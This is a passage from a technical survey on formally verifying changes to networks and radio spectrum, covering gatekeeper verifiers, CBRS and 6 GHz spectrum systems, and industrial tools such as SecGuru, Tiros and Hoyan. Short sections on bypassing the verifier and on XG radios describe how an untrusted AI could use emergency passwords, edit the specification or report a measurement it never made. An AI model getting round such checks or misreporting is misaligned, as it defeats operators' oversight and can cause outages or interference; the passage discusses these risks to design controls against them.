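Suppose an energy-saving program and a maintenance program both use version 60 of the snapshot, in which both paths to the branch are working. The energy program requests to switch off the direct line overnight, and the verifier accepts because traffic can go through R2. The maintenance program requests to take down the link between R2 and R3 for a repair, and the verifier accepts because traffic can use the direct line. When both programs act, the branch loses its connection.

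If *S* is the snapshot and *a* and *b* are the two changes, the verifier has proved φ(*S* + *a*) and φ(*S* + *b*). Neither proof implies φ(*S* + *a* + *b*). Operators are likely to meet this problem as they automate one job at a time. Viettel, for instance, has certified systems for both coverage and energy use. These could conflict, though the energy system restores capacity when quality falls. According to TelecomTV, TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, has warned that isolated AI agents could create separate systems that make independent decisions.

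One remedy is to make each approval valid only for the version that the verifier checked. When the energy program acts, the snapshot becomes version 61. The maintenance program's approval is for version 60, so the gatekeeper refuses to apply the change and checks it again, and this time the check fails. However, the rule allows only one change per version. If checking takes an hour and another program changes the network every ten minutes, every approval will be out of date before it can be used.

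The gatekeeper could instead check pending changes together. If each change may or may not go ahead, ten pending changes have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, though the gatekeeper can skip combinations of changes that provably don't affect each other. It could also require every approved state to survive one link failure. That rule would have stopped the energy program at once, since switching off the direct line leaves only one path. But the company could never save energy on that line, and a margin of one failure may not be enough when three programs act together.

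Version numbers don't cover every change. A digger may cut a cable after the check without anyone editing a configuration, so the proof still has to allow for failures. The snapshot may also be incomplete, because some devices report late. Guo and colleagues designed Flash to give consistent results from incomplete information, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest devices. On the data plane of one large network, it was 9,000 times faster than verifiers that process updates one at a time.

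### Hydra: checks in the packets' path

Runtime verification checks what a system does while it runs. In *Hydra*, Renganathan argues for it because it needs no model of the network. Hydra makes programmable switches check each packet that passes through them.

In one of Renganathan's examples, each switch has a colour, and a packet may only cross switches of a single colour. The operator writes this rule in a language called Indus. The program has three parts:

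- The first switch writes its colour into the packet.
- Each switch on the path adds its own colour to the record.
- The last switch compares the colours and drops the packet if they differ.

A compiler turns the rule into P4 code and merges it with the switch's forwarding program. The checking code keeps its own data, so a wrong forwarding entry doesn't corrupt the check. Indus can express any network-wide property that can be written in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about sequences of events. It can also store values on a switch from one packet to the next. To check load balancing, the switches keep counts for their output ports, and Hydra reports to the control plane if the counts differ too much.

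If the three-site company had programmable routers, the first one could write its name into each packet. R3 would then drop any packet for the door controllers that had started at another site. This would protect them even if traffic moved to the unfiltered line, but only a check before deployment could find the fault before any packet took that path. The two methods catch different faults:

| Fault | Check before deployment | Hydra |
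|---|---|---|
| a link failure would expose the door controllers | finds it in advance, if the proof covers that failure | drops each forbidden packet when it arrives |
| a mistyped ACL makes R2 drop all traffic to the branch | finds it in advance | misses it, because the packets never reach the last router, where the check runs |
| a forwarding bug sends packets the wrong way | misses it if the model lacks the bug | catches it when a packet breaks the rule |
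| an engineer types a wrong route by hand | misses it if the change bypasses the verifier | catches it when a packet breaks the rule |
| the specification lacks a requirement | misses it | misses it |

Renganathan's team installed checks on a test network at Princeton that runs Aether, an open-source platform for private 4G and 5G networks. When they deliberately added forwarding rules that sent packets out of the wrong port, Hydra detected the packets immediately. A more persuasive result is in the published paper, also called *Hydra*, which confirms a subtle bug in Aether's 5G core that would have been hard to find by analysing the code. The checks added little delay, and Aether's program needed no extra processing stages on the switch.

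Hydra still relies on trusted software. Its checks and the forwarding code run on the same chip and go through the same compiler, so one fault could affect both. Hydra also needs programmable switches, although Renganathan suggests that ordinary switches could supply the records and leave the checking to equipment at the edge.

Yaseen, Arzani and colleagues, in *Aragog*, apply runtime verification to firewalls, proxies and address translators, which are hard to check in advance.

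### Language-model assistants in daily use

Large cloud companies have introduced language models mainly to help their engineers. Alibaba's BiAn analyzes monitoring data after a failure and ranks the devices most likely to be responsible, and an engineer decides what to do. ByteDance's NetAssistant is a chatbot that runs diagnostic procedures for staff who suspect the network is causing a problem. Meta's Confucius supports a wider range of management tasks and connects its agents to the company's existing tools, including those that validate critical operations. The companies report that these systems are useful in production, and Alibaba reports that BiAn helps engineers find faulty devices faster, but these are the developers' own assessments.

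In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a system has little authority if a person must approve each action, and more if it handles routine cases alone and refers unusual ones to a person. They argue that greater authority requires evidence that the system understands the network well enough, and that verification and rollback can't make up for poor knowledge of the network.

An assistant that can only read data may still contribute to an outage. Suppose the link between R2 and R3 has failed, but the assistant wrongly reports a fault in the direct line. If the engineer accepts the diagnosis and restarts that line, the branch loses its last connection. Human approval adds little protection if the engineer sees only the assistant's explanation. A verifier could warn that the restart would disconnect the branch, but only if the command passes through it.

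Telecommunications companies claim to have gone further. NBN Co, for example, says the agent carries out the repair itself. Even so, the research firm TeckNexus found that none of the 50 operators it tracks had removed human reviewers from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News.

### Ways around the check

Engineers need a way to bypass the verifier, because an outage may make it unreachable. Operators therefore keep emergency accounts and out-of-band access, a separate connection to the routers that works when the main network does not. Removing every bypass would ensure that each change is checked, but it could leave nobody able to repair the network. Other bypasses are less deliberate, such as an old script with a saved password or a vendor's support engineer who connects directly.

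To limit the damage from changes that bypass the gatekeeper, an operator can set routers to accept ordinary changes only from the gatekeeper and make emergency passwords expire after an hour. A program can also compare each router's running configuration with the approved one. Clemm and colleagues propose a similar comparison between intended and actual states to detect drift. Such a check could have revealed the lines that ByteDance's switches deleted when an operator disabled a group of BGP neighbours, but it finds an unapproved change only after the change has taken effect.

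Automation can also undo an emergency repair. If an engineer switches off a link by hand because it is corrupting packets, a closed loop may treat this as drift from the approved configuration and switch the link back on. Emergency access therefore has to pause the loop, and the operator has to take a new snapshot and verify it before automatic changes resume.

An untrusted AI's permissions have to enforce the separation between proposing changes and approving or applying them. An agent that can read an emergency password can change a router without approval, and one that can edit the specification can get a harmful change approved. Instructing the agent to use the gatekeeper doesn't prevent either. The agent should be able to submit proposals and read the results, but have no access to the routers' passwords, the specification or the verifier's code.

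## Machine-checkable rules for radio spectrum

Unlike a misconfigured router, which mostly harms its owner's traffic, a misconfigured radio transmitter can disrupt other people's equipment, so governments decide who may transmit. Some of their rules are precise enough for a program to check, and in the United States programs already do this for hundreds of thousands of transmitters.

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that radios use. A receiver picks up unwanted transmissions on the frequency it is tuned to, and if they are strong enough, it can't recover the wanted signal. Regulators have traditionally prevented this interference by giving each user exclusive rights to a band of frequencies in some area. This wastes spectrum if, for example, a band is reserved for naval radars and no ship is nearby. Under a sharing scheme, others may use the band as long as they don't interfere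 with users who have higher priority. The existing users, or incumbents, usually have the highest priority.

### Permission and prediction

Let *q* be a request to transmit at a certain place, time, frequency and power. A sharing system should grant it if

*L(q)* holds, and *I(v)* ≤ limit(*v*) for every protected receiver *v*.

The logic of the rule, *L*, covers who may transmit, where, when and at what power. A program can decide *L(q)* exactly by comparing numbers and licences. It can only predict *I(v)*, the interference that would arrive at *v*, because that depends on hills, buildings, antennas and the weather.

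Engineers measure signal strength in dBm, where *x* milliwatts equal 10 log₁₀ *x* dBm. Adding 10 dB multiplies the power by ten, and adding 3 dB roughly doubles it. Signals are very weak when they arrive. A signal at −100 dBm, for example, has a power of one ten-billionth of a milliwatt.

### Radios that ask before they transmit

In the 2000s, the US military research agency DARPA ran the neXt Generation (XG) programme to build radios that find and use idle frequencies. An early report by the US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL (2005), describes an architecture for these radios and a first machine-readable policy language. SRI, a research institute that worked on a later phase, explains in *XG Policy Control* that regulators and spectrum holders would first have to be convinced that such radios follow the rules.

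SRI separated the part of the radio that looks for opportunities to transmit from the part that gives permission. Wilkins, Denker and colleagues (2006), in *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios*, call these the system strategy reasoner and the policy reasoner. The strategy reasoner may be as complicated as its designers like, but it must not transmit until the policy reasoner approves the request. A regulator can then certify the policy reasoner and each policy once, and for each new radio test only whether it follows the policy reasoner's decisions.

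They wrote the policies in CoRaL, a language based on a restricted form of logic. Its rules allow or disallow a transmission if some formula holds. One of their examples allows a radio to use the frequencies from 5180 to 5250 MHz. Another lets it transmit at up to 10 milliwatts if the strongest signal it has sensed is at most −80 dBm. Suppose a single rule requires both. The policy reasoner fills in the values from the request and simplifies what remains:

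| Request | What remains of the rule | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5200 MHz, 10 mW, sensed −90 dBm | true | yes |
| 5300 MHz, 10 mW, sensed −90 dBm | false | no |
| 5200 MHz, 10 mW, no measurement | sensed power ≤ −80 dBm | yes, if the radio can show this |

After the third reply, a simple radio might try another frequency, while a more capable one would take the measurement and resubmit its request. Like a verifier's counterexample, the missing conditions are more useful than a bare refusal. Denker, Elenius and colleagues (2007) describe this in *Coral* as a way to discover opportunities for sharing spectrum, since the reasoner derives what would make a transmission valid.

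CoRaL's designers limited the language, as NetKAT's did, to keep its questions decidable and quick to answer. They also made the policy reasoner stateless, so it remembers nothing between requests. They argue that a reasoner with memory might be nearly impossible for regulators to verify.

A stateless reasoner has to rely on the facts that come with the request. If a hill separates a radio from a distant transmitter, the radio may fail to detect the transmitter and still interfere with a receiver within range of both. An untrusted AI in charge of the strategy could also report a measurement it never made. To prevent this, the evidence would have to come from sensors that the AI can't alter, and the radio's own transmitter would have to stay off without the reasoner's approval.

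Regulators also have to translate their rules correctly. In the draft by Wilkins and colleagues, the English version of the sensing rule sets the threshold at −80 dBm, but the CoRaL version sets it at −80.0E-2, which is −0.8. If both numbers are in dBm, the formal rule would let a radio transmit over a signal about 80 million times stronger than intended.

The IEEE 1900.5 standards continued this work. The first, from 2011, sets out requirements for policy languages and the systems that use them. A companion standard, 1900.5.2, defines models of how a system uses spectrum, which a program can use to check whether two systems are compatible. Santos et al. (2020) describe a later framework that evaluates requests and explains which policies it applied. The framework was part of a prototype spectrum manager used in live field exercises with government and commercial radios.

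### The Citizens Broadband Radio Service

The largest test of automated permission came from a civilian regulator. In 2015, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for sharing the frequencies around 3.5 GHz, which naval radars use. The band now runs from 3550 to 3700 MHz, and the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) has three tiers:

| Tier | Users | Protection |
|---|---|---|
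| Incumbent Access | naval radars and other existing users | from both other tiers |
| Priority Access | companies with licences bought at auction | from general users |
| General Authorized Access | anyone with an approved device | none |

General users can always count on at least 80 MHz, just over half the band.

A Spectrum Access System (SAS) decides which base stations may transmit. A base station first registers its location and antenna details, then requests a range of frequencies and a maximum power. The SAS checks the tier rules, calculates the interference at protected places, and grants or refuses the request. A base station with a grant has to keep checking in so that the SAS can withdraw the grant.

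Sensors along the coast alert the SAS when a radar is operating. Under the FCC rules, the SAS then has 300 seconds to confirm that each affected device has stopped transmitting or moved to a free frequency. The rules therefore allow a few minutes of possible interference, so a specification such as "no device ever interferes with a radar" would be stricter than the rules.

By May 2026, operators had deployed more than 440,000 CBRS devices with 1.3 million grants, according to Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert* (2026). CBRS thus controls access to spectrum at a scale that XG never reached. But the evidence that a SAS calculates correctly comes from testing. The FCC required laboratory tests and a trial deployment before approving a SAS.

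Andy Clegg, a former Google engineer who helped create CBRS, points out in Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) that neither the FCC's rules nor the SAS standards deal with interference from adjacent channels. Transmitters leak some power into neighbouring frequencies, so a SAS can follow its specification and still grant two requests whose transmissions interfere with each other. The leak matters more at higher power, which the FCC is considering for the band. Clegg opposes that change, but his claim about the missing rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on that view.

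A gatekeeper of this kind can also become unavailable. In September 2026, the SAS operator Federated Wireless asked for an emergency waiver of the radar-sensing rules in areas that Hurricane Lowell might hit (FCC, 2026). If a storm disables the sensors, a SAS can assume that a radar is always present and shut down commercial service when people badly need it, or assume that none is present and leave radars unprotected. A proof about the software cannot determine which choice is better. The FCC (2026) had granted an earlier storm waiver, with conditions, in July.

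Google, one of six companies authorised to run a SAS, will close its system on 10 June 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*). Federated had about 85% of the market in June 2026, according to *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026). An error in Federated's program could therefore affect most of the band.

### Two transmitters that each pass

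Suppose a protected receiver can tolerate −101 dBm of interference, and two transmitters would each put −103 dBm there. Checked alone, each passes with 2 dB to spare. To check them together, the program has to convert to milliwatts before adding:

10^(−10.3) + 10^(−10.3) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ mW, or about −100 dBm.

The limit of −101 dBm is 0.79 × 10⁻¹⁰ mW, so together they exceed it. The energy and maintenance programs failed in the same way, because each made a change that was safe on its own but the two changes together cut off the branch.

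XG's stateless reasoner could not detect the problem unless the second radio's request included the first radio's signal. A SAS can, because it keeps a record of its grants and can compute

*I(v)* = Σ *pᵢ* · *gᵢ(v)*,

where *pᵢ* is the power of transmitter *i* in milliwatts and *gᵢ(v)* the fraction of it that reaches *v*. With several SAS operators, even this isn't enough. If one company's SAS grants the first request and another's grants the second, each sees −103 dBm. The operators therefore have to exchange records and recalculate, which they normally do overnight.

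Dividing the limit in advance would avoid the exchange. If *n* transmitters each have an equal share, each may contribute at most

−101 − 10 log₁₀ *n* dBm.

The limit for each transmitter is about −104 dBm if there are two and −121 dBm if there are a hundred. Each SAS could then check its own requests without information about the others. But with the limit set for a hundred, an SAS would have to refuse a lone transmitter at −110 dBm because 99 others might appear, so much of the band would stay idle.

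### Wi-Fi at 6 GHz

Incumbents that stay in one place are easier to protect than ships. In 2020, the FCC opened 5.925–7.125 GHz to unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi access points. Standard-power access points have fixed locations and need permission from an Automated Frequency Coordination (AFC) system. An access point sends its location to the system, which returns the frequencies and powers it may use there without harming licensed services. As with CBRS, the FCC approved these systems after laboratory tests and public trials.

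In January 2026, the FCC added a class of device that can move around. Its *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) lets these devices transmit at up to 24 dBm, about a quarter of a watt, in two parts of the band. The FCC explains that a geofencing system calculates zones around microwave links and radio observatories where the devices may not use their frequencies. Most of the physical calculations are therefore done before a device asks to transmit, and its position then only has to be compared with the zones. An error in a zone affects every device that relies on it.

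### Can a prediction be a guarantee?

Take a transmitter with an effective power of 30 dBm, or one watt, at 3600 MHz and 10 km from the receiver. Across open space, the signal would lose

20 log₁₀ 10 + 20 log₁₀ 3600 + 32.4 ≈ 123.6 dB

and arrive at −93.6 dBm, well above the limit of −101. Suppose a model that includes hills and buildings predicts a loss of 133 dB. The signal would then arrive at −103 dBm, and the transmitter would pass.

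The open-space figure is close to a worst case, which is what Dalrymple and colleagues want from a world model that can't be exact. But to meet the limit on this assumption, a transmitter would need to be about 24 km away, which would exclude it from more than five times the area that a 10 km radius would. The figure is also not a strict bound, since reflections can strengthen a signal and some weather carries signals far beyond the horizon with little loss.

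The alternative is to bound the probability of a violation. Suppose real signals differ from the model's prediction by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 dB. A predicted −103 dBm then has a 40% chance of exceeding the limit. For a 5% chance, the prediction would have to be −114 dBm or lower. This is a guarantee in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense, but only if the 8 dB figure is right. With many transmitters, it also depends on whether the errors are independent, because unusual weather may strengthen all the signals at once.

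CBRS shows how much depends on this choice. In Communications Daily's *Recent CBRS Updates Could Mean 'Dramatic Improvement' for Users* (2024), Richard Bernhardt of the Wireless ISP Association, whose members use the band, says the first rules were made to "overprotect" incumbents. PolicyTracker's *Updated research notes chart CBRS progress* reports that regulators later let SAS operators change how they model interference, which shrank most of the areas that protect radars. The change followed a study by the FCC, the Navy and the federal spectrum agency, NTIA. It could improve service for 72 million people, according to Telecompetitor's *CBRS Band Coverage Poised to Improve for 72M People*.

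Radars kept their priority over commercial users, and only the prediction of who would disturb them changed. A formal proof that a SAS applied the rules correctly could have been valid both before and after the change, even though the two versions would give different answers to the same request. The FCC is considering a similar change at 6 GHz. Its *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* proposal would let AFC systems account for the signal that some access points lose through a building's walls. If a system assumed 15 dB of loss for an access point beside an open window, it could allow roughly 30 times too much power.

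### Checking an AI's choices

If an AI chooses the channel, power or beam, a checker can apply the same tests without knowing why it chose them:

| The AI chooses | The checker needs |
|---|---|
| a channel | the rules for the band and the incumbents nearby |
| a power level | the predicted signal at each protected receiver, added to everyone else's |
| a beam | the antenna's strength in the direction of each protected receiver |

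A check of only frequency and transmitter power would miss a change in beam direction. If the AI turns a beam, it could raise the power at the protected receiver by 10 dB, from −103 dBm to −93 dBm. Because an antenna may change beams too quickly for a new calculation each time, the operator could test every available beam in advance and let the AI choose only among those that pass.

These checks protect other people's receivers. Operators also want to protect their own customers in the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and antennas that connect phones. That requirement is harder to check because the effect of an action depends on where customers go and what they do next.

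Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues tried this at Ericsson with an AI that learns how far to tilt antennas (*Safe RAN control*, 2021). Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal nearby and reduces interference with other cells, but too much tilt leaves distant users without coverage. They used data from the AI's training to build a simplified model of how each tilt affects the network. A model checker searches this model for sequences of events that violate a formula, and a "shield" blocks any action with at least a 10% probability of leading to a violation.

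In a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6% for one specification. The AI's total reward also rose by 68.5%. Almost a fifth of the states were still unsafe, and the threshold is one reason. If ten actions in a row each had an independent 10% chance of causing a violation, all ten would be safe only 35% of the time. Another reason is the model, which groups similar states together and leaves out features that aren't in the specification. If no safe sequence exists, the researchers weaken the specification by trial and error.

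One of their formulas also differs from its English description, which requires that the antenna "never overshoots", meaning that its signal never reaches too far into other cells. The formula requires only that at some point it does not overshoot, so an antenna that overshot for all but a moment would satisfy it.

Speed is a further obstacle. Open RAN, an architecture that lets operators combine equipment and control programs from different vendors, has a control loop that runs every 10 milliseconds to one second. In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) consider exact methods such as SMT solvers too slow for this loop. Their faster "verifier" is a decision tree that predicts a user's service class from traffic data. A wrong prediction may indicate that the AI is treating that user oddly. On data from an emulated network, the tree was right 82% of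 the time for one AI and 91% for another. This can help engineers find faults, but it is not a proof about the AI's next action, and an operator who investigated every mismatch would have to check up to 18% of cases.

Energy saving is better suited to proof, because switching off a cell is a slower and simpler decision. ARIA funded the Net AI project to work on energy saving in radio access networks. The main risk is that if a program switches off a cell at night and a crowd arrives, the neighbouring cells may not have room for everyone. In *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification*, Metere, Ye and colleagues (2024) used PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities, to look for the thresholds at which saving more energy starts to reduce service. They acknowledge that their models are simplified.

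Work closer to deployment has relied on testing. A British project switched off cells and reduced the number of active antennas when demand was low. UKTIN's *ARIANE II D11.7 Project Closure Report* (2026) claims that tests with hundreds of simulated users "exercised all possible real-world scenarios", which no set of tests can do.

Recent proposals put more control in parts that people can inspect. *Agentic Open RAN* (2026) uses AI agents to turn an operator's intent into fixed-format policies and leaves fast decisions to deterministic code. *VeraRAN* (2026) proposes certifying a plan for the radio network before any part of it takes effect. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) lists formal verification alongside shields and fallback controllers. It also warns that a common way of training AI to respect limits typically satisfies them only on average, which could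 still allow a serious overload on a busy evening.

None of these works reports a formal verifier that approves an AI's actions in a commercial radio network, and no such deployment appears to be publicly documented. SAS and AFC systems check requests from real transmitters, whatever program makes them, but regulators trust those systems because they passed tests.

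## Use by cloud providers and network operators

A few large cloud companies have used formal verifiers on their own networks for years. They describe these tools as being "in production", which can mean several things:

| Use | How it works | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Offline audit | an engineer occasionally checks a copy of the configurations | somebody may correct it later |
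| Routine monitoring | a program checks the live network every day or continuously | engineers get an alert, but the fault is already in the network |
| Gate | the verifier checks each change before it takes effect | the change waits until somebody corrects it |
| Service | customers check networks that they have configured themselves | the customer decides |

Minesweeper's check of 152 cloud networks was an offline audit. The argument for guaranteed-safe AI requires that every change be checked, which only a gate before deployment can ensure.

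### Microsoft's SecGuru and RCDC

SecGuru checks ACLs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019) dates SecGuru's first use to 2013, which makes it one of the earliest industrial uses of network verification. According to Microsoft, it replaced reviews in which engineers worked out by hand what an ACL update would do.

SecGuru turns each ACL into a logical formula. Some ACLs, unlike the one on R2, let a "deny" rule override every "permit" rule regardless of order. If *Aᵢ* and *Dⱼ* are the conditions in the permit and deny rules, such a list lets a packet through when

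(*A₁* ∨ *A₂* ∨ ...) ∧ ¬*D₁* ∧ ¬*D₂* ∧ ...

Engineers write contracts that the ACLs must satisfy. For example, one contract forbids customers' machines from reaching the remote-login ports of management devices. SecGuru then uses Z3, an SMT solver, to search for a packet that the ACL permits and the contract forbids. Z3 returns one packet at a time, so SecGuru expands each result into ranges of addresses and ports. In an example from *Network Verification* (Bjørner, 2016), one set of ranges describes all 2²⁷ (about 134 million) violating packets.

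Azure has used SecGuru to monitor its devices' configurations, which stream into the tool so that violations raise alerts. It also used SecGuru to check changes to the ACLs at the network's edge before they were applied, while engineers reduced the ACLs from more than 2,700 to 1,000. Bjørner reports that these changes had no major impact on any service, which is encouraging for such a risky clean-up. However, he does not report how many errors SecGuru caught, so its contribution is unclear.

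RCDC, short for Reality Checker for Data Centers, checks forwarding tables. It replaces a property of the whole data centre with a contract for each device. Suppose every rack of servers has a rack switch, each cluster of racks shares several cluster switches, and core switches connect the clusters. To ensure that every rack can reach every other, the contracts might be:

- A rack switch delivers traffic for its own rack and sends everything else up to the cluster switches.
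- A cluster switch sends traffic for each of its racks down to that rack and everything else up to the core.
- A core switch sends traffic for each cluster down to that cluster.

If every switch meets its contract, a packet for a rack in another cluster travels up two links and down two. It can't loop, because no switch sends it back up once it has started down. The checker needs only one switch's table at a time, so many checks can run in parallel without a consistent snapshot of the whole network.

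Slides by Tantsura (2022) describe a checker with the same design, probably RCDC or a successor. It derives contracts from records of the network's layout and uses Z3 to check more than 100,000 devices continuously. A violation triggers an automatic or manual repair. *S2* reports that earlier configuration verifiers could not handle more than a tenth as many devices. This checker has an easier task, however, because it reads tables that the switches have already computed. Tantsura also describes testing a change in advance by applying it to an emulated copy of the network, which Z3 then checks.

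### Amazon's Tiros, Reachability Analyzer and Zelkova

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents virtual networks to customers, who choose their own address blocks, routes and firewall rules. A customer might want to know whether anyone on the internet can log into one of their machines over SSH, a remote-login protocol. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, a tool that answers such questions without sending any packets.

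Tiros builds one logical problem from the customer's question, a snapshot of their network, and a specification of how AWS's network components behave. The researchers wrote the specification separately for three programs: Soufflé, which runs Datalog, the language that Batfish's developers stopped using; MonoSAT, an SMT solver with built-in reasoning about paths in graphs; and Vampire, a general theorem prover.

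For MonoSAT, each possible hop is an edge that is open only for certain packets. For a machine with the address 10.0.0.5, one constraint is

source ≠ 10.0.0.5 ⇒ the edge out of the machine is closed.

MonoSAT then looks for a packet header that leaves a chain of open edges from the internet to some machine's SSH port.

The researchers took a random sample of 10,000 customer snapshots from December 2018. The median query took 1.39 seconds with MonoSAT and 5.1 seconds with Soufflé. Vampire did not scale well enough to use. On one artificial network of 10,000 machines, however, MonoSAT took almost an hour, while Soufflé took 81 seconds, because the network had a vast number of possible paths and MonoSAT needed a separate run for each.

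*Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, claims that Tiros can check all network paths "in milliseconds". The fastest MonoSAT query in the sample took 0.8 seconds. Although that is fast enough for a security scan, the discrepancy is a reason to prefer the papers to Amazon's announcements.

Customers have had access to Tiros since 2018 through Amazon Inspector, a security service that ran six reachability checks at the time of the paper. Backes and colleagues describe the service as available to millions of customers, but that figure does not show how many use it. AWS also uses Tiros to produce some of the evidence for its payment-card security audits. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses a custom version to check new network designs before deployment, to prove that they contain no path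 an intruder could use to take data out.

VPC Reachability Analyzer, a later service built on Tiros and MonoSAT, helps customers find out why a connection fails. (A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is one customer's isolated network.) The customer names a source and a destination, and can specify ports or components that the path must include or avoid. If no path exists, the tool returns a "blocked path", which is a complete path to the destination along with every setting that blocks it. Bayless, Backes and colleagues describe blocked paths in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*.

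To find which settings to change, the tool treats the customer's settings as constraints that it may relax. If *F* is the full set of constraints, it looks for a subset *C* such that *F* without *C* has a solution, but adding back any member of *C* leaves no solution. The members of *C* are the settings to change.

In one example, a machine with no public address can't reach the internet. The tool may find that the customer would have to loosen a firewall rule and give the machine a public address. A customer who wants to keep the machine private can instead require the path to use an address translator, and the tool then finds that the route to the translator is missing. Most diagnostic tools stop at the first device that drops the packet, so a customer might loosen the firewall before discovering that the approach was wrong.

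The analyzer finds a path whenever one exists, but only for the features it models. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* notes that the analyzer does not consider whether the servers behind a load balancer are healthy. The analyzer also does not support firewall rules based on lists of domain names. A "reachable" result therefore means that the modelled settings allow the packet through, which doesn't guarantee that a working server will respond.

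Zelkova, a related AWS tool, analyses access policies instead of routes. These policies control who may use a resource, such as stored files, and under what conditions. Customers can use Zelkova to audit existing policies or to prevent the creation of incorrect ones (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2019, *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*). Zelkova covers a risk that Tiros misses, since a policy may give strangers access to a file even if every network path is as the customer intended.

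### Alibaba's Hoyan

Hoyan checks the wide-area network that connects Alibaba's data centres to each other and to outside internet providers. This network is much less regular than the network inside a data centre. Alibaba's engineers considered dividing the proof into local checks, as Lightyear does, but found the local specifications hard to write. Hoyan therefore simulates the whole network.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage*, explain how one simulation can cover many failures. Hoyan attaches to each route a formula for the conditions under which it exists. In the three-site network, R1's route to the branch through R2 would have the condition

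up(R1–R2) ∧ up(R2–R3).

As routes spread, Hoyan discards any whose condition is impossible or requires more than *k* failures. For *k* = 3, only about 2% of the conditions remained on average, which kept the SMT solver's formulas small. Checking route and packet reachability across the entire network for up to three failures took about four hours on one server.

At first, at most 50% of Hoyan's predicted routes matched the real routing tables for half of the address blocks. The main reason was that vendors implement the same command differently. For instance, a command to remove private network numbers from a route's path removes all of them on one vendor's routers but stops at the first number that isn't private on another's.

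Alibaba's engineers built a tuner that compares the routes Hoyan predicts with those on live routers and traces each mismatch to where it first appears. This narrows the cause to about ten lines of configuration, and a developer then corrects the model. Most corrections took 13 to 46 lines of code. After six months, the predictions were entirely right for 95% of the address blocks.

Ye and colleagues also state that Hoyan had no false positives or false negatives in the most recent year, but they had not proved its algorithms correct, so this can only mean that nobody noticed any. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *New Evolution of Hoyan* that Alibaba later found 16 more vendor-specific behaviours. They also acknowledge that Hoyan may settle on a different stable state from the live network.

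Since 2017, the network has grown from a few hundred routers to more than 2,000, with millions of address blocks and billions of traffic flows. Hoyan now divides the work among several servers. With ten servers, it simulates all the routes in 6.6 minutes and the traffic in another 3.6.

Hoyan does both routine monitoring and checks before changes. Every day it runs dozens of checks on the live configurations. Engineers also submit high-risk changes to it by hand, on the order of ten times a week, and the automation that makes low-risk changes calls it on the order of 100 times. Two cases show the kind of error it finds:

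- Engineers planned to change the preference of manually configured routes from 1 to 150 on hundreds of routers. A lower number wins. On two old routers, BGP routes had a preference of 30, so they would have displaced the manual routes there.
- An engineer wanted to move traffic for some IPv6 addresses to another internet provider. Hoyan confirmed that the traffic would move, but it also predicted an overload. The engineer had typed `ip-prefix` instead of `ipv6-prefix`, and that vendor's routers would have applied the change to every IPv6 address.

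At least one harmful change also passed Hoyan's checks. An operator correctly specified what the change should do but forgot to require that everything else stay the same. Other routes changed, and the engineers had to undo the change. Alibaba now adds the missing requirement by default, much as Rela's specifications do.

When Alibaba introduced routers from new vendors, engineers began using Hoyan's predictions as the standard. After a change, they compared the live network with the prediction and could roll back if the two differed. These comparisons help them find faults in the routers as well as in Hoyan's model.

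### Batfish, Oracle, Google and the carriers

Batfish is the main verifier with users in many organisations. In the 2023 keynote *Network verification*, Mahajan counts more than 50 companies that use it and over 1,700 people in its online chat group, some of whom may only have asked a question. Batfish's developers say it is also the basis of Oracle's Network Path Analyzer, which Oracle's cloud customers can use to check their virtual networks, but they give no figures for that service.

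Speed no longer seems to be an obstacle. Batfish can read the configurations of the largest network its developers tested, compute nearly 16 million routes and answer 100 reachability queries in five minutes on a laptop.

Brown and colleagues report that companies that generate configurations automatically tend to use Batfish to check where packets will go. Most companies still make changes by hand, and they more often use it for simpler checks, such as whether every rule that a router refers to exists. An engineer at one such company wanted to change how the network connected to its internet provider and thought only two routers needed editing. After several rounds with Batfish, the number had risen to ten.

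Batfish invariably finds errors in networks that have evolved over many years, but engineers often leave these errors alone. Correcting an old error takes work and may introduce a new one, so engineers treat it as a background task unless the risk is serious. They are more willing to correct new errors immediately.

Google could not get Batfish to work on its global network. It developed SwitchV for its own switches, which are controlled by central software. SwitchV takes a P4 model of how a switch should behave and generates tests that compare the real switch with the model. It screens switch software more than configurations, and it relies on tests rather than proofs.

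None of these tools comes from a telecommunications carrier. TM Forum's Level 4 validations of carriers are not evidence that they use formal verification. Carriers may use verifiers, including Batfish, without publishing about it.

### Why large clouds succeeded first

In *Putting network verification to good use*, Beckett and Mahajan (2019) call the use of verification "still sparse" outside a handful of large cloud providers. Most respondents to the later survey by Google's engineers had never tried verification.

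Large clouds build their data centres to a few regular designs, which makes them easier to verify. RCDC's contracts work because every rack switch has the same role. An office network that has grown for twenty years would need a different contract for almost every device. Brown and colleagues describe Batfish users who have started to choose designs and commands partly because Batfish can check them easily.

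Large clouds also find it easier to obtain an accurate model. *One Click Formal Methods* (2019) lists the lack of a system model as a major difficulty in applying formal methods to large systems. AWS designed the virtual components that Tiros describes, so it can look up how they behave. Alibaba buys its routers from several vendors, so it had to discover how they behave. It had enough staff to do this and to maintain Hoyan, which a company with three network engineers would not. The 2025 paper on Hoyan has 25 authors, all from Alibaba Cloud.

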